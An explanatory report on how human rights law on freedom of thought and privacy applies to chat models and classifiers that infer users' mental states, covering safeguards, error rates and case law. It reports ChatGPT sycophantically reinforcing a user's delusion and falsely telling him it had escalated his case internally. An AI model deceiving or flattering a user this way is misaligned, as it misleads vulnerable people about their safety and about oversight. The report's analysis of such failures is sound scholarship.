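# Freedom of thought law and chat models that infer users' mental states from text

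## What chat models infer about their users, and which laws apply

Chat models are AI systems, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that answer typed messages in ordinary language. People write to them about taxes and broken code, but also about grief, anger and religious doubt. Some messages contain signs of the user's state of mind, and a model that detects them may soften its tone or add a crisis line number to its answer. The companies that run the models also use classifiers, which are models that assign a message, a conversation or a whole account to a category such as "possible suicide risk". A classifier's result can lead to routing, in which the company passes the conversation to a different model or set of rules, or to referral, in which it passes the user's details or messages to the police or another outside authority.

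Mental-state inference means drawing a conclusion about what a user feels, believes or intends that goes beyond what the user said. It affects many people at vulnerable moments. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other mental health help. Among users in severe psychological distress, almost half had done so.

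### Reading and inferring

A model or classifier infers a mental state when it adds something to what the user wrote. A rough test is whether the user could fairly reply, "I never said that." A user who writes "I have been depressed since March" has stated a mental state, and a model that responds to the statement has read it rather than inferred it. The distinction is not always clear, because the same sentence might be a line from a short story or a bitter joke, and a system has to rule those out before it can take the words literally.

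Three invented users show how much the added part can vary.

User A asks for help with a letter to a landlord and adds that none of it will matter after Friday. A does not mention any feelings, so a system that flags the message for suicide risk is inferring distress. The inference may be right, or A may be moving out on Friday.

User B, a student, spends three weeks asking about an extremist manifesto and expresses growing approval of it, but names no plan or target. B has stated an opinion outright. A system that flags B for radicalization adds a prediction that the opinion will lead to action.

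User C asks the model to confirm that it has been sending coded messages. C has stated, or at least presupposed, a belief. Inferring that C is losing touch with reality adds a judgment about C's mind. C might instead be writing a thriller or testing what the model will agree to.

In each case the system may attribute to the user a thought that the user never had. Lawyers who work on freedom of thought treat such an inferred thought as a legal problem even when it is false. Susie Alegre, a human rights lawyer, says in The Breaker's interview *Freedom of thought is freedom from manipulation* that this is because whoever acts on an inference can penalise a person for it whether or not it is correct. She also describes companion chatbots as products designed to infer what is going on in users' heads from what they type, and then to use those inferences to draw them in further. For opinions, Alegre's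 point about false inferences has firmer support in the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011), which rules out impairing anyone's rights on the basis of "actual, perceived or supposed opinions" and so covers B even if B was only writing an essay.

### The inner realm and the outward one

Human rights law distinguishes mental life from its expression and protects the two very differently. The forum internum is a person's inner thought, conscience, belief and opinion. The forum externum is the outward expression or practice of thoughts and beliefs, such as prayer in a church, a pamphlet or a speech.

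Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), the main UN treaty on civil liberties, grants freedom of thought, conscience and religion in its first paragraph. Its third paragraph allows states to restrict only the freedom to *manifest* a religion or belief. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 22* (1993), an authoritative interpretation of the article, says that Article 18 permits no "limitations whatsoever" on freedom of thought, that this freedom extends to thought "on all matters", and that nobody may compel a person to reveal their thoughts. ODIHR's *Think Again* (2025), a policy brief from the human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, also includes the right to hold opinions, protected by Article 19(1) of the same treaty, in the forum internum, the inner sphere of thought and belief.

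Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights has the same structure. The *Guide on Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2026), written by staff of the European Court of Human Rights, describes the right to hold a belief as "absolute and unconditional". A state may not dictate a person's beliefs or use coercion to change them. The right to manifest a belief can be limited because acting on a belief may affect others.

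The grounds for restriction differ even within the forum externum. A state may limit the manifestation of a belief to protect public safety, order, health, morals or the rights of others, but the UN Human Rights Committee reads that list strictly and excludes national security. Article 19(3), which governs expression in general, includes it. A government could therefore cite national security to restrict B's messages if they are expression, but not if they are the practice of a belief. It could not restrict them on any ground if they belong to the forum internum.

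### Why it matters whether a right is absolute

A qualified right is one that a state may limit on stated grounds. Privacy is the main example here. Article 8 of the European Convention protects private life and correspondence. When a state interferes with either, the European Court of Human Rights asks whether the interference was in accordance with the law, pursued a legitimate aim and was necessary in a democratic society. In answering these questions, the court seeks a fair balance between the interests of the individual and those of the community. An absolute right involves no such balancing because no public interest can justify limiting it, so the court decides only whether the right applies.

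*Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010), a European Court of Human Rights case about police violence, shows how an absolute right works. In 2002 German police were holding a man who had kidnapped an 11-year-old boy. An officer threatened the man with intolerable pain unless he revealed where the boy was, and after about ten minutes he did. The boy was already dead, which the officers had not known, as Oette recounts in *Gäfgen before the European Court of Human Rights*. The judges accepted that the officers had been trying to save the boy's life, but held that this could not justify the threat. Article 3 of the Convention, which bans torture and inhuman or degrading treatment, leaves no room for "justifying factors or balancing of interests", regardless of what the suspect has done or what the officers intended.

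Circumstances mattered in *Gäfgen* at an earlier stage, when the judges decided whether the threats were severe enough to fall under Article 3. They considered how long the threats lasted, what fear they caused, whether the officers had planned them and what they were for. They classed the threats as inhuman treatment but not torture. The case has nothing to do with freedom of thought, but it shows that the parties to a dispute over any absolute right will focus on whether the conduct meets the threshold for that right to apply.

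Suppose a law required companies to scan chats for suicide risk, and User A challenged it. If A relied on the right to privacy, the government could argue that scanning saves lives, and a court would weigh that benefit against the intrusion and ask whether a less intrusive measure would work. If the court accepted that the scan interfered with A's freedom of thought, it could not treat the lives saved as a justification. The government's lawyers would therefore mainly argue that scanning typed messages does not reach A's thoughts at all.

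The difference in protection between freedom of thought and privacy grows during emergencies. Article 4 of the ICCPR lets states suspend many of their duties, including those under Article 17 on privacy, during a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation. States may never suspend Article 18, which protects freedom of thought.

Roberts (2019), a doctoral thesis that draws on all the case law under Article 9, challenges the standard picture of an absolute inner realm and a qualified outer one. Her later book, *Freedom of Religion or Belief in the European Convention on Human Rights*, argues that in practice the Strasbourg judges weigh competing considerations in every Article 9 case. On her account, a matter's closeness to the forum internum is the weightiest factor on the applicant's side, but it is one of several, and she proposes a loose model of concentric circles instead of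 two separate realms. The Court's own guide follows the standard picture, though it does not bind the judges. If Roberts is right about what they do, a claim by User B under Article 9 could still be weighed to some extent against public safety. Her argument concerns the Strasbourg court and does not affect the UN committee's position that no limitation is allowed.

### The instruments and who enforces them

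Five instruments bear on mental-state inference in Europe, and the first of them reaches well beyond it.

| Instrument | What it covers here | Who made it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICCPR | Art. 17: privacy. Art. 18: thought, conscience and religion. Art. 19: opinion and expression | UN General Assembly, 1966; binds states that ratify it | UN Human Rights Committee, which reviews states and hears complaints but cannot compel them |
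| European Convention on Human Rights | Art. 8: private life and correspondence. Art. 9: thought, conscience and religion | Member states of the Council of Europe, 1950 | European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, through binding judgments against states |
| EU Charter of Fundamental Rights | Art. 7: private life and communications. Art. 8: personal data. Art. 10: thought, conscience and religion | EU institutions, 2000; binding since 2009 | National courts and the EU's Court of Justice, where EU law applies |
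| AI Act | AI systems, including those that recognise emotions | European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2024 | The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Personal data, with stricter rules for data on health, political opinion or religious belief | European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2016 | National data protection authorities and courts |

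The Convention and the Charter deliberately overlap. According to the European Court of Human Rights, Article 10 of the Charter protects freedom of thought in the same way as Article 9 of the Convention, so that court and an EU court should start from the same understanding of that right.

The two treaties at the top of the table bind states, and the companies that run chat models are private. User A therefore cannot bring a case against such a company at the European Court of Human Rights, but can bring one against a state for failing to protect A from the company. The Court holds that states have "positive obligations" to secure respect for private life even between private parties. It applied this in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), where a private employer had monitored a man's online messages. States have some latitude in how they meet these obligations, and for less serious acts a remedy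 in the civil courts can be enough. If the police demand, receive or act on a user's chats, the state itself is interfering and must justify it.

The AI Act and the GDPR bind companies directly. Under the AI Act, a company's duties depend on its role. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) lists six main categories of actor, including importers and distributors, but providers and deployers matter most for chat models. According to the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. OpenAI is the provider of ChatGPT, and a university that licenses a chat model for its students is a deployer. A company that builds a classifier and runs it over its own users' messages appears to be both, since the Act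 counts a developer's first use of its own system as putting it into service. Users A, B and C, chatting at home, are neither, because the definition of deployer excludes personal, non-professional use.

Roles also help decide who supervises an AI system. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises an amendment that gives the AI Office exclusive competence over an AI system when the same provider, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and its underlying general-purpose model. There are exceptions, mainly where a specialised regulator already supervises the sector. Digital Policy Alert's timeline lists the new competence as in force since 2 August 2026. The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, therefore supervises the best-known chat products. A small firm that builds a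 counselling app on another company's model will normally answer to a national authority.

### An undefined right and a rule that leaves out text

Freedom of thought is the strongest of these protections and the least settled. *Freedom of thought* (Shaheed, 2021), a report by the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, found that international law does not define "thought" and that the scope of the right remains "largely underdeveloped". The drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the ICCPR's forerunner, had in mind the persecution of scientists, dissidents and free thinkers, but they debated only briefly what the freedom covered. The UN Human Rights Committee has since decided complaints about freedom of thought under other rights, with one possible exception, and the Strasbourg court has similarly sidestepped the freedom. Shaheed proposed four possible attributes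 of the right: not having to reveal one's thoughts, not being punished for them, not having them impermissibly altered, and having an environment in which people can think freely.

The missing definition matters for the three users. The legal scholar Nita Farahany, whom Shaheed consulted, counts only mental products with rich or substantive content as thoughts, and ranks emotions and preferences below them. On that view, B's opinions easily qualify, but A's despair may not. Other scholars reject the distinction because feelings incline people toward certain thoughts. ODIHR leaves open when an intrusion on mental privacy calls for the absolute protection of freedom of thought, and when the qualified protection of privacy is enough.

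The AI Act has the opposite defect. It defines its subject, but too narrowly. Under the Act, an emotion recognition system is an AI system for "identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" from biometric data, meaning personal data from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as an image of a face. Typed words are not ordinarily biometric data. A company would therefore be running an emotion recognition system if it used a camera to look for despair in A's face, but not if it looked for despair in A's sentence about Friday. For the sentence, A is left with privacy and data protection law, which covers text but allows a company or a government to argue that its reasons were good enough.

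## How a chat model infers a user's state from text, and how often it is right

How the law treats A's sentence about Friday depends partly on how much of A's writing the system takes in, who sees its conclusion and how often that conclusion is wrong. Companies describe the first two in some detail. On accuracy, they mostly publish scores for their models' replies, but a good reply doesn't prove that the model inferred the user's state correctly.

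Companies inferred private facts from ordinary records before chat models existed. Cheong's *Manipulative Technologies, Privacy, and Free Speech Values* describes how the retailer Target predicted which customers were pregnant from their purchases of 25 products, including unscented lotion, and how the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica profiled voters' personalities from Facebook data. Both companies used data that people produced while doing something else, whereas chat users write whole sentences about themselves, which a general language model can interpret without a purpose-built data set. In a pilot study that Cheong cites, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored above human benchmarks for emotional awareness in text.

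### What the system reads

The smallest possible input is a single message, and A's is ambiguous. The rest of the conversation may settle what A meant, and the chat model already has that text because it needs the earlier messages to answer coherently. Other possible inputs are the user's saved memories, other conversations and account history.

OpenAI extended its detection toward these larger inputs in 2026. *Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that a message can look harmless on its own and still form part of a worrying pattern, within one long conversation or across several. User B's messages fit that description, because no single question about a manifesto shows much, and only a system that compares three weeks of messages could detect growing approval.

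*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) introduces safety summaries, which are short, factual notes about earlier conversations written by a model trained for safety reasoning. ChatGPT can use them in a later chat if a serious risk arises. The notes are for cases of self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time but does not specify how long, and it does not mention any way for users to read or correct them. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Accuracy matters more to users, because a mistaken note about one conversation can distort how the model interprets the next.

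### Where the inference happens

The chat model can draw the inference itself as it answers, without a separate step. The computation that chooses its next words also takes in the hopelessness of A's earlier words, and the reply comes out gentler. Companies train their models to do this. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company writes detailed guides to the features of sensitive conversations and to good and bad replies. Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* describes reinforcement learning that rewards Claude for replies that match human raters' preferences and Anthropic's own idea of Claude's character. An inference of this kind may leave no record except the reply.

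The inference can also fail without anyone noticing. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes a user who has not slept for two nights and enthusiastically says he is invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT at that time might not have recognised the danger, and could have reinforced the idea by exploring it with curiosity. C's question about coded messages poses the same difficulty for a model.

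A separate classifier reads the same text without replying to it and typically outputs a score between 0 and 1 for a category such as suicide risk. Anthropic runs a small model of this kind on active Claude.ai conversations. It is designed to flag both possible suicidal thoughts and fictional scenarios that centre on suicide or self-harm. A flag on a novelist's conversation therefore implies nothing by itself about the novelist's mental state, and becomes an inference about it only if someone treats it as one.

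Classifiers can also be applied to the model's side of the conversation. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed over a million words of chats in which ChatGPT had led Allan Brooks to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands. Adler found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. If a model keeps agreeing that a user has discovered something momentous, a company could infer from such flags that the user is losing touch with reality. When Brooks asked ChatGPT to report the episode, it answered that it was escalating the conversation inside OpenAI and that his distressed language automatically triggered a flag. Adler lists both statements among ChatGPT's false promises, so a user cannot reliably learn from the model whether a system has flagged him.

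The third method is a probe, which reads the model's internal activity. As a language model processes text, it turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations. To build a probe, researchers take the activations *h* for many example texts that people have labelled "distressed" or "not distressed". They then fit a set of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the following formula gives a value near 1 for the distressed texts and near 0 for the others:

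$$P(\text{distressed}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

A probe takes little extra computation, because the chat model has already computed *h*, and it can detect a signal that does not appear in the reply. It measures the model's activity rather than A's brain activity, so its only evidence about A is what A typed. Anthropic's and OpenAI's descriptions of their safeguards do not mention a probe for users' distress. OpenAI lists classifiers, reasoning models, hash matching (which compares files with known ones), blocklists and unspecified "other monitoring systems".

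Whichever method a company chooses, people have to decide which examples count as distress. If they label every text that mentions suicide as distress, the system learns to recognise a topic rather than a state of mind. It has a better chance of learning to recognise the state if they label only texts by people whom a clinician has assessed, but such texts are much harder to obtain.

### Thresholds and human review

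Somebody must choose the threshold score at which the system responds. Sensitivity is the share of people in the mental state whom the system flags, and specificity is the share of people not in that state whom it does not flag. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity, because the system flags more people in both groups.

OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off in a footnote, writing that it has to "tolerate some false positives" to detect a useful share of unsafe conversations. In August 2025 it reported that ChatGPT had also sometimes let through content that it should have blocked, usually because a classifier underestimated the severity, and that it was adjusting the thresholds. For alerts to parents, the company prefers false alarms to missed alerts. eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens* quotes it as accepting that it "might sometimes raise an alarm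 when there isn't real danger".

The right threshold for flagging a user depends on what happens to the user next. A crisis line shown under an answer briefly irritates a novelist flagged by mistake, but a police visit could do far more harm. Companies also move their thresholds. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to a Canadian minister that the company had made its criteria for police referral more flexible and would now refer an account like the one it had only banned before the Tumbler Ridge attack. The same messages can therefore lead to a ban one year and a referral the next, even if nobody has learned anything more about the user's mind.

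Before OpenAI takes more serious action on a flagged exchange, human reviewers read the exchange, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time. OpenAI says it uses reviewers because automated systems may pick up a signal "without fully capturing intent or nuance". Reviewers then dismiss the case, act on it or pass it on for deeper investigation. It is less clear how much attention each case receives. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the millions of ChatGPT messages it has to review.

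### What the company does with a flag

OpenAI has described a wider range of responses than the other companies discussed here. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that the company began routing chats with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which take longer to answer and, according to OpenAI, apply safety guidelines more consistently. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* describes a newer option that lets an adult user name one person whom the company may alert. The table includes these responses and those in OpenAI's posts of August 2025 and April 2026.

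| Response | What sets it off | Do staff review the case first? | Who outside OpenAI learns of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentler or more cautious answer | Signs of distress or possible harm | No | Nobody |
| Crisis line | Suicidal intent | No | Nobody |
| Routing to a reasoning model | Signs of acute distress | No | Nobody |
| Notice to a parent | Possible acute distress on a teenager's linked account | Yes | The parent |
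| Notice to a trusted contact | Serious concern about suicide | Yes | The person the user chose |
| Ban | Breach of the usage policies, such as planning violence | Yes, for flagged accounts | Usually nobody |
| Referral | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others | Yes | The police |

Suppose A has named a sister as a trusted contact in ChatGPT. If an automated system flags A's message for human review, ChatGPT tells A that it may notify the sister. If the reviewers share the concern, she receives a short message saying that A discussed suicide in a potentially worrying way. In its sample message, OpenAI warns that its systems "may not reflect" what the user is feeling at that moment. The sister does not receive a transcript, which would help her judge whether the inference about A is right.

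A's messages would probably not reach the police. In August 2025 OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to them, out of respect for users' privacy, and the referral criteria it published in April 2026 concern harm to others. B is more likely to be referred, and ChatGPT could also end B's chat. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that ChatGPT will be able to do this when a user keeps fixating on hurting another person (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*).

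Anthropic says that when its classifier flags a conversation with Claude, a banner directs the user to a helpline through a partner whose network covers more than 170 countries. Anthropic's *Crisis helpline support in Claude* also offers users a safety plan. When a user or a third party reports a concern about someone's safety, Anthropic follows a separate internal procedure, in which it assesses how specific and imminent the suicide risk is. A Meta spokesperson told Education Week (2025) that the company trains its AIs not to hold age-inappropriate discussions of self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers and to connect them with expert resources. The statement doesn't explain how Meta detects that a teenager needs this response.

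OpenAI publishes more detail about some of these responses than others. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives exact counts for the first half of 2026: 620 government requests for data other than content, 146 for content, 28 emergency requests and 126,597 child safety reports. For referrals over possible violence, the company has said only that it made more than 200 in the third quarter. Rijo points out that it did not disclose how many conversations it had drawn them from, how many led to arrests or how the total compares with earlier quarters. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to particular measures.

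### How many users show signs

In October 2025, OpenAI published the best-known estimates of how common these states are among chat users in a typical week. The news site Platformer converted the estimates into numbers of people, using ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
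| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

One user can show several signs, so adding up the rows would count some people more than once. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* put the company's weekly users at more than 900 million. If the shares were the same, about 630,000 users would show signs of psychosis or mania and 1.35 million would show signs of suicidal planning. But the shares may have changed. In May 2026, OpenAI called such cases uncommon without giving a new estimate.

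To produce the figures, OpenAI defined each type of sign in its guides, had outside mental health experts review the definitions, and estimated how often real conversations met them. It warned that the estimates might change significantly as its methods improve. The warning matters because false positives can outnumber true positives when a signal is rare. A system with a specificity of 99.85% would flag about 0.15% of users even if none of them were suicidal. OpenAI did not publish the sensitivity or specificity behind its estimates, so outsiders cannot tell how much such errors affect them.

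The figures also describe what users write, so the number of people in each state could be higher or lower. They omit someone who is planning suicide but asks ChatGPT only for recipes, and they might include a screenwriter working on a scene about suicide.

OpenAI published one figure on agreement among experts. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 model responses and agreed with one another 71–77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. They were not judging whether the user was psychotic or suicidal. Some of that agreement would arise by chance. If clinicians rated half of all responses desirable, two of them judging at random would agree 50% of the time. On that assumption, 71–77% corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of 0.42 to 0.54, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. OpenAI calls the reliability "fair". Clinicians would probably agree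 no more closely about a stranger's mental state than about a reply they could read in full.

### What the published tests measure

The companies' test scores are high, at least for short exchanges. Anthropic tested its late-2025 models on single messages that involved a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, and Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 98.6% of the time. In longer simulated conversations, the figure fell to 86%. The older Opus 4.1 scored 97.2% on single messages but only 56% in the longer conversations, a large difference between the two models that barely showed in the single-message test. In a harder test, Anthropic had models take over real conversations that older versions had sometimes handled badly. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 91% of these and Opus 4.1 in 36%.

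OpenAI ran automated tests on sets of more than 1,000 difficult conversations each. The version of GPT-5 that it introduced in October 2025 followed the company's guidelines in 91% of conversations about self-harm and suicide, 92% about psychosis, mania and similar conditions, and 97% about emotional reliance. The previous version scored 77%, 27% and 50%. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to produce bad replies, so the error rates overstate how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

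None of these scores measures sensitivity or specificity for detecting a mental state. A model that recommended a crisis line whenever the word "suicide" appeared would respond acceptably to many people at risk without distinguishing them from anyone else. Anthropic partly guards against this by including harmless requests in its test, such as questions about research on suicide prevention, and Opus 4.5 refused only 0.075% of them. But answering a researcher's question does not show that the model correctly judged the researcher's state of mind. Anthropic gives no accuracy figure for the classifier that triggers its crisis banner.

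Checking how often a model infers people's states correctly requires ground truth, an independent record of the state each person was in. In Anthropic's single-message tests, the staff who wrote the prompts also decided which ones signalled danger, so the "user" has no state of mind beyond what the staff intended. For real conversations, a study could use annotators' opinions, a questionnaire that users fill in, a clinical diagnosis or later events. Annotators' opinions are the weakest for present purposes. If annotators think that A sounds suicidal and a classifier agrees, the classifier is marked correct even if A was not suicidal and was only moving house.

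Outside testers have found that chatbots are worse at detecting a user's problem when they have to infer it than when the user states it. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for families, and a Stanford laboratory for mental health innovation tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. The chatbots had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm, but consistently failed to recognise other mental health conditions that affect young people. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) covered conditions from continuing anxiety and depression to acute crises, and rated the risk "unacceptable". Meta's spokesperson told Education Week that the testers had finished before the company introduced important updates.

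Common Sense Media returned to the subject in 2026, when OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17. Its testers used accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent's account, as well as unlinked accounts for 17-year-olds, both before and after the launch (Common Sense Media, *ChatGPT for Teens*). *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the safeguards did not work as marketed and that the new version behaved much like the old one. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers the missing alerts. An alert may be missing because a classifier overlooked the message, a reviewer dismissed it or the notice went astray, and its absence alone does not show which. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* notes that OpenAI had not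 disclosed how often its systems fail to send a warranted alert, or how long alerts take to reach parents.

Testers who pose as teenagers in crisis can count how often the system fails to send an alert, but they learn almost nothing about how often it flags people by mistake. Counting false alarms would require a large sample of teenagers who are not in crisis but who complain, joke and write song lyrics.

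Article 15 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, requires providers to report indicators of accuracy and possible error rates for automated content moderation. OpenAI writes in its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* that human oversight supplements its automated tools, and refers readers to accompanying spreadsheets for the data, which sort cases by the type of illegal content or rule violation. An error rate for one of these categories would show how often OpenAI was wrong that a message broke a rule, not how often it was wrong about the person who wrote it.

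Averages can also hide differences between groups. A classifier that learned mostly from standard American English may take a dialect's ordinary exaggeration for despair, or miss despair that a second-language speaker expresses through an unfamiliar idiom. A classifier may also misread someone who describes hearing God's voice in the normal vocabulary of their church. In the posts discussed above, OpenAI and Anthropic did not break down their results by language, dialect, religion or ethnicity, so the results cannot show whether or how often such errors occur.

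The closest evidence for C comes from a test of whether Claude could change course in real conversations where it might already have been telling users what they wanted to hear. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 changed course in 10% of cases and its smaller Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic had not selected conversations that had gone wrong, so some may have needed no correction, but the company saw significant room for improvement. There is less evidence for B. The scores cover suicide, self-harm, delusion, emotional reliance and harm to others, but none measures whether a system can distinguish a student who is becoming dangerous from one who is writing an essay.

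### What a correct flag rate depends on

Even an accurate system can be wrong about most of the people it flags. The share of flagged users who really are in the state is the positive predictive value. It depends on sensitivity, specificity and the base rate, which is the share of all users who are in the state:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{base rate}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{base rate} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{base rate})}$$

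The probability that a flag is correct is the share of all users whom the system flags correctly, divided by the share it flags either correctly or by mistake. When the state is rare, nearly all users are not in it, so even a small error rate among them can produce more false flags than correct ones, even if the system detects most of the users who are in that state.

Illustration 1, on suicide risk, assumes a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 99%, and a base rate of 0.15%, which is taken from OpenAI's estimate. No company has published the sensitivity and specificity of its own system. Among a million users, 1,500 would be at risk, and the system would flag 1,350 of them and miss 150. It would also flag 1% of the other 998,500, or 9,985 people. About 12% of the 11,335 flagged users would therefore be at risk.

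In a second illustration, 1 user in 100,000 is planning an attack, and a better system has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. Among ten million users there are 100 such people, and the system flags 90 of them. It also flags about 10,000 other users, so fewer than 1% of its flags are right.

The first system would need a specificity of about 99.86% for half of its flags to be correct while still catching 90% of the people it looks for. The second would need 99.999%, or roughly one false alarm per 100,000 innocent users. Measuring such a low rate would take a very large sample, since a trial with 10,000 innocent users would probably produce no false alarms.

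Human review works as a second test. If reviewers keep 90% of the correct flags and dismiss 90% of the mistaken ones, the share of flags that are correct rises from 12% to 55% in the first illustration and from just under 1% to about 7% in the second. Both systems then catch only 81% of the people they are meant to find, because reviewers dismiss some real cases. The calculation assumes that reviewers and the classifier make different mistakes, which is optimistic when both read the same ambiguous sentence.

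At 900 million users, the first system would flag about 10 million people, far more than any team could review carefully. The second would flag about 900,000. OpenAI made just over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, so either its automated systems flag far fewer people than either system would, or its staff dismiss nearly all of the flags. The number of referrals is not enough to determine which is true, or how many of the referrals were correct.

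If eight people see a helpline number and only one needs it, most of them would probably accept this, so a low positive predictive value is no reason to remove the number. But it is a serious objection to sending police to all eight homes.

### Why more context means more intrusion

The obvious way to correct a wrong inference is to read more of the user's messages. In the first illustration, A has a 12% chance of being at risk once flagged. If the system then finds that A earlier asked about hiring a removal van, and such questions are ten times as common among flagged users who are not at risk as among those who are, the chance falls to about 1%. If it instead finds that A has been giving away treasured possessions, and this is ten times as common among flagged users who are at risk, the chance rises to about 57%. Either finding makes the system more likely to treat A correctly.

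OpenAI's tests also suggest that context helps. When it trained ChatGPT to use earlier parts of a long conversation, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Across separate conversations, the gains on its default model were 39% and 52%, respectively. The company did not give the starting points, so a 50% improvement might mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%. In 2025 OpenAI also acknowledged that parts of a model's safety training can degrade over a long exchange. It later reported over 95% reliability in difficult long conversations, but that figure also measured the model's replies rather than its inferences about users.

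But a system cannot know beforehand which old message will clear A, so to find the mention of the removal van it has to go through whatever else A wrote, which may include a medical question, a quarrel with a partner or doubts about God. If it saves what it learns as a summary, the inference also outlasts the conversation. Most of this extra reading is of messages from people who are not in the state that the system looks for. In the first illustration, 88 of every 100 flagged conversations belong to such people, and the company has to read more of their writing to discover that they were wrongly flagged.

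## What the absolute protection of thought forbids

Reading more of a user's messages prevents some mistaken flags, and under privacy law a company or a government can offer that benefit as a justification. Freedom of thought allows no such justification, so the legal questions are what the right forbids and whom it binds. The few decided cases leave much of this unsettled.

### A rule without exceptions

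Under Articles 4 and 18 of the ICCPR, states may not limit freedom of thought or suspend it in an emergency. In General Comment No. 22, the UN Human Rights Committee says that no one can be compelled to reveal their thoughts. It bases this rule on Article 18(2), which bans coercion that would impair someone's freedom to have or adopt a belief, and on Article 17, which protects privacy.

Because the protection against revealing thoughts rests partly on Article 17, which forbids only "arbitrary or unlawful" interference, a government could argue that it is partly a matter of privacy and to that extent qualified. The committee rules this out for coercion, since it says that states may never restrict the freedom from coercion to have or adopt a religion or belief. It does not address someone who learns a thought without coercing anybody, as a company that runs a classifier usually does.

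A government's lawyers can argue that a typed message is not thought, that nobody did anything forbidden to the thought, or that the state was not responsible. The first argument raises a large question of its own.

ODIHR lists criteria that scholars have proposed for distinguishing freedom of thought cases from privacy cases. They include how severe the mental effects were, how personal the revealed content was, whether the method undermined or bypassed the person's control over their own thoughts, how vulnerable the person was and how much power the other side had. A judge in a privacy case would look at many of the same facts, but the list doesn't include public benefit. A government could therefore argue that a scan barely affected the person scanned, but not that rescuing someone else justified it.

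### Being made to reveal a thought

The first of Shaheed's four attributes is the freedom not to reveal one's thoughts, which he says arguably includes staying silent without explaining why. This attribute has the most case law of the four, nearly all of it about religion.

In *Affaire Alexandridis c. Grèce* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights said that people have a right not to disclose their convictions, and not to have to behave in a way from which others could deduce them. In November 2005, a newly appointed lawyer had gone before an Athens court to take the oath Greek law required. The presiding judge asked him to put his right hand on the Gospel. He replied that he was not an Orthodox Christian and wanted to make a solemn declaration instead. She let him, but the official record stated that he had sworn on the Gospel. The European Court held that the procedure violated Article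 9 because it presumed every lawyer to be Orthodox, and he could correct that presumption only by revealing part of what he believed.

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Sinan Işık v. Turkey* (2010) concerned a member of the Alevi community whose identity card gave his religion as "Islam". A Turkish court refused to change the entry after the state's Directorate of Religious Affairs advised that the Alevi faith was an interpretation of Islam. Turkey argued that nobody had forced Işık to disclose anything and that a 2006 law now let citizens leave the religion box blank. The European Court placed the right not to disclose one's religion in the forum internum and found a violation by six votes to one. The majority thought a blank box would not solve the problem, because its holder would stand out from everyone who had filled it in. The dissenting judge thought this went too far, since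 a person who asks for a blank box tells the authorities nothing about what he believes.

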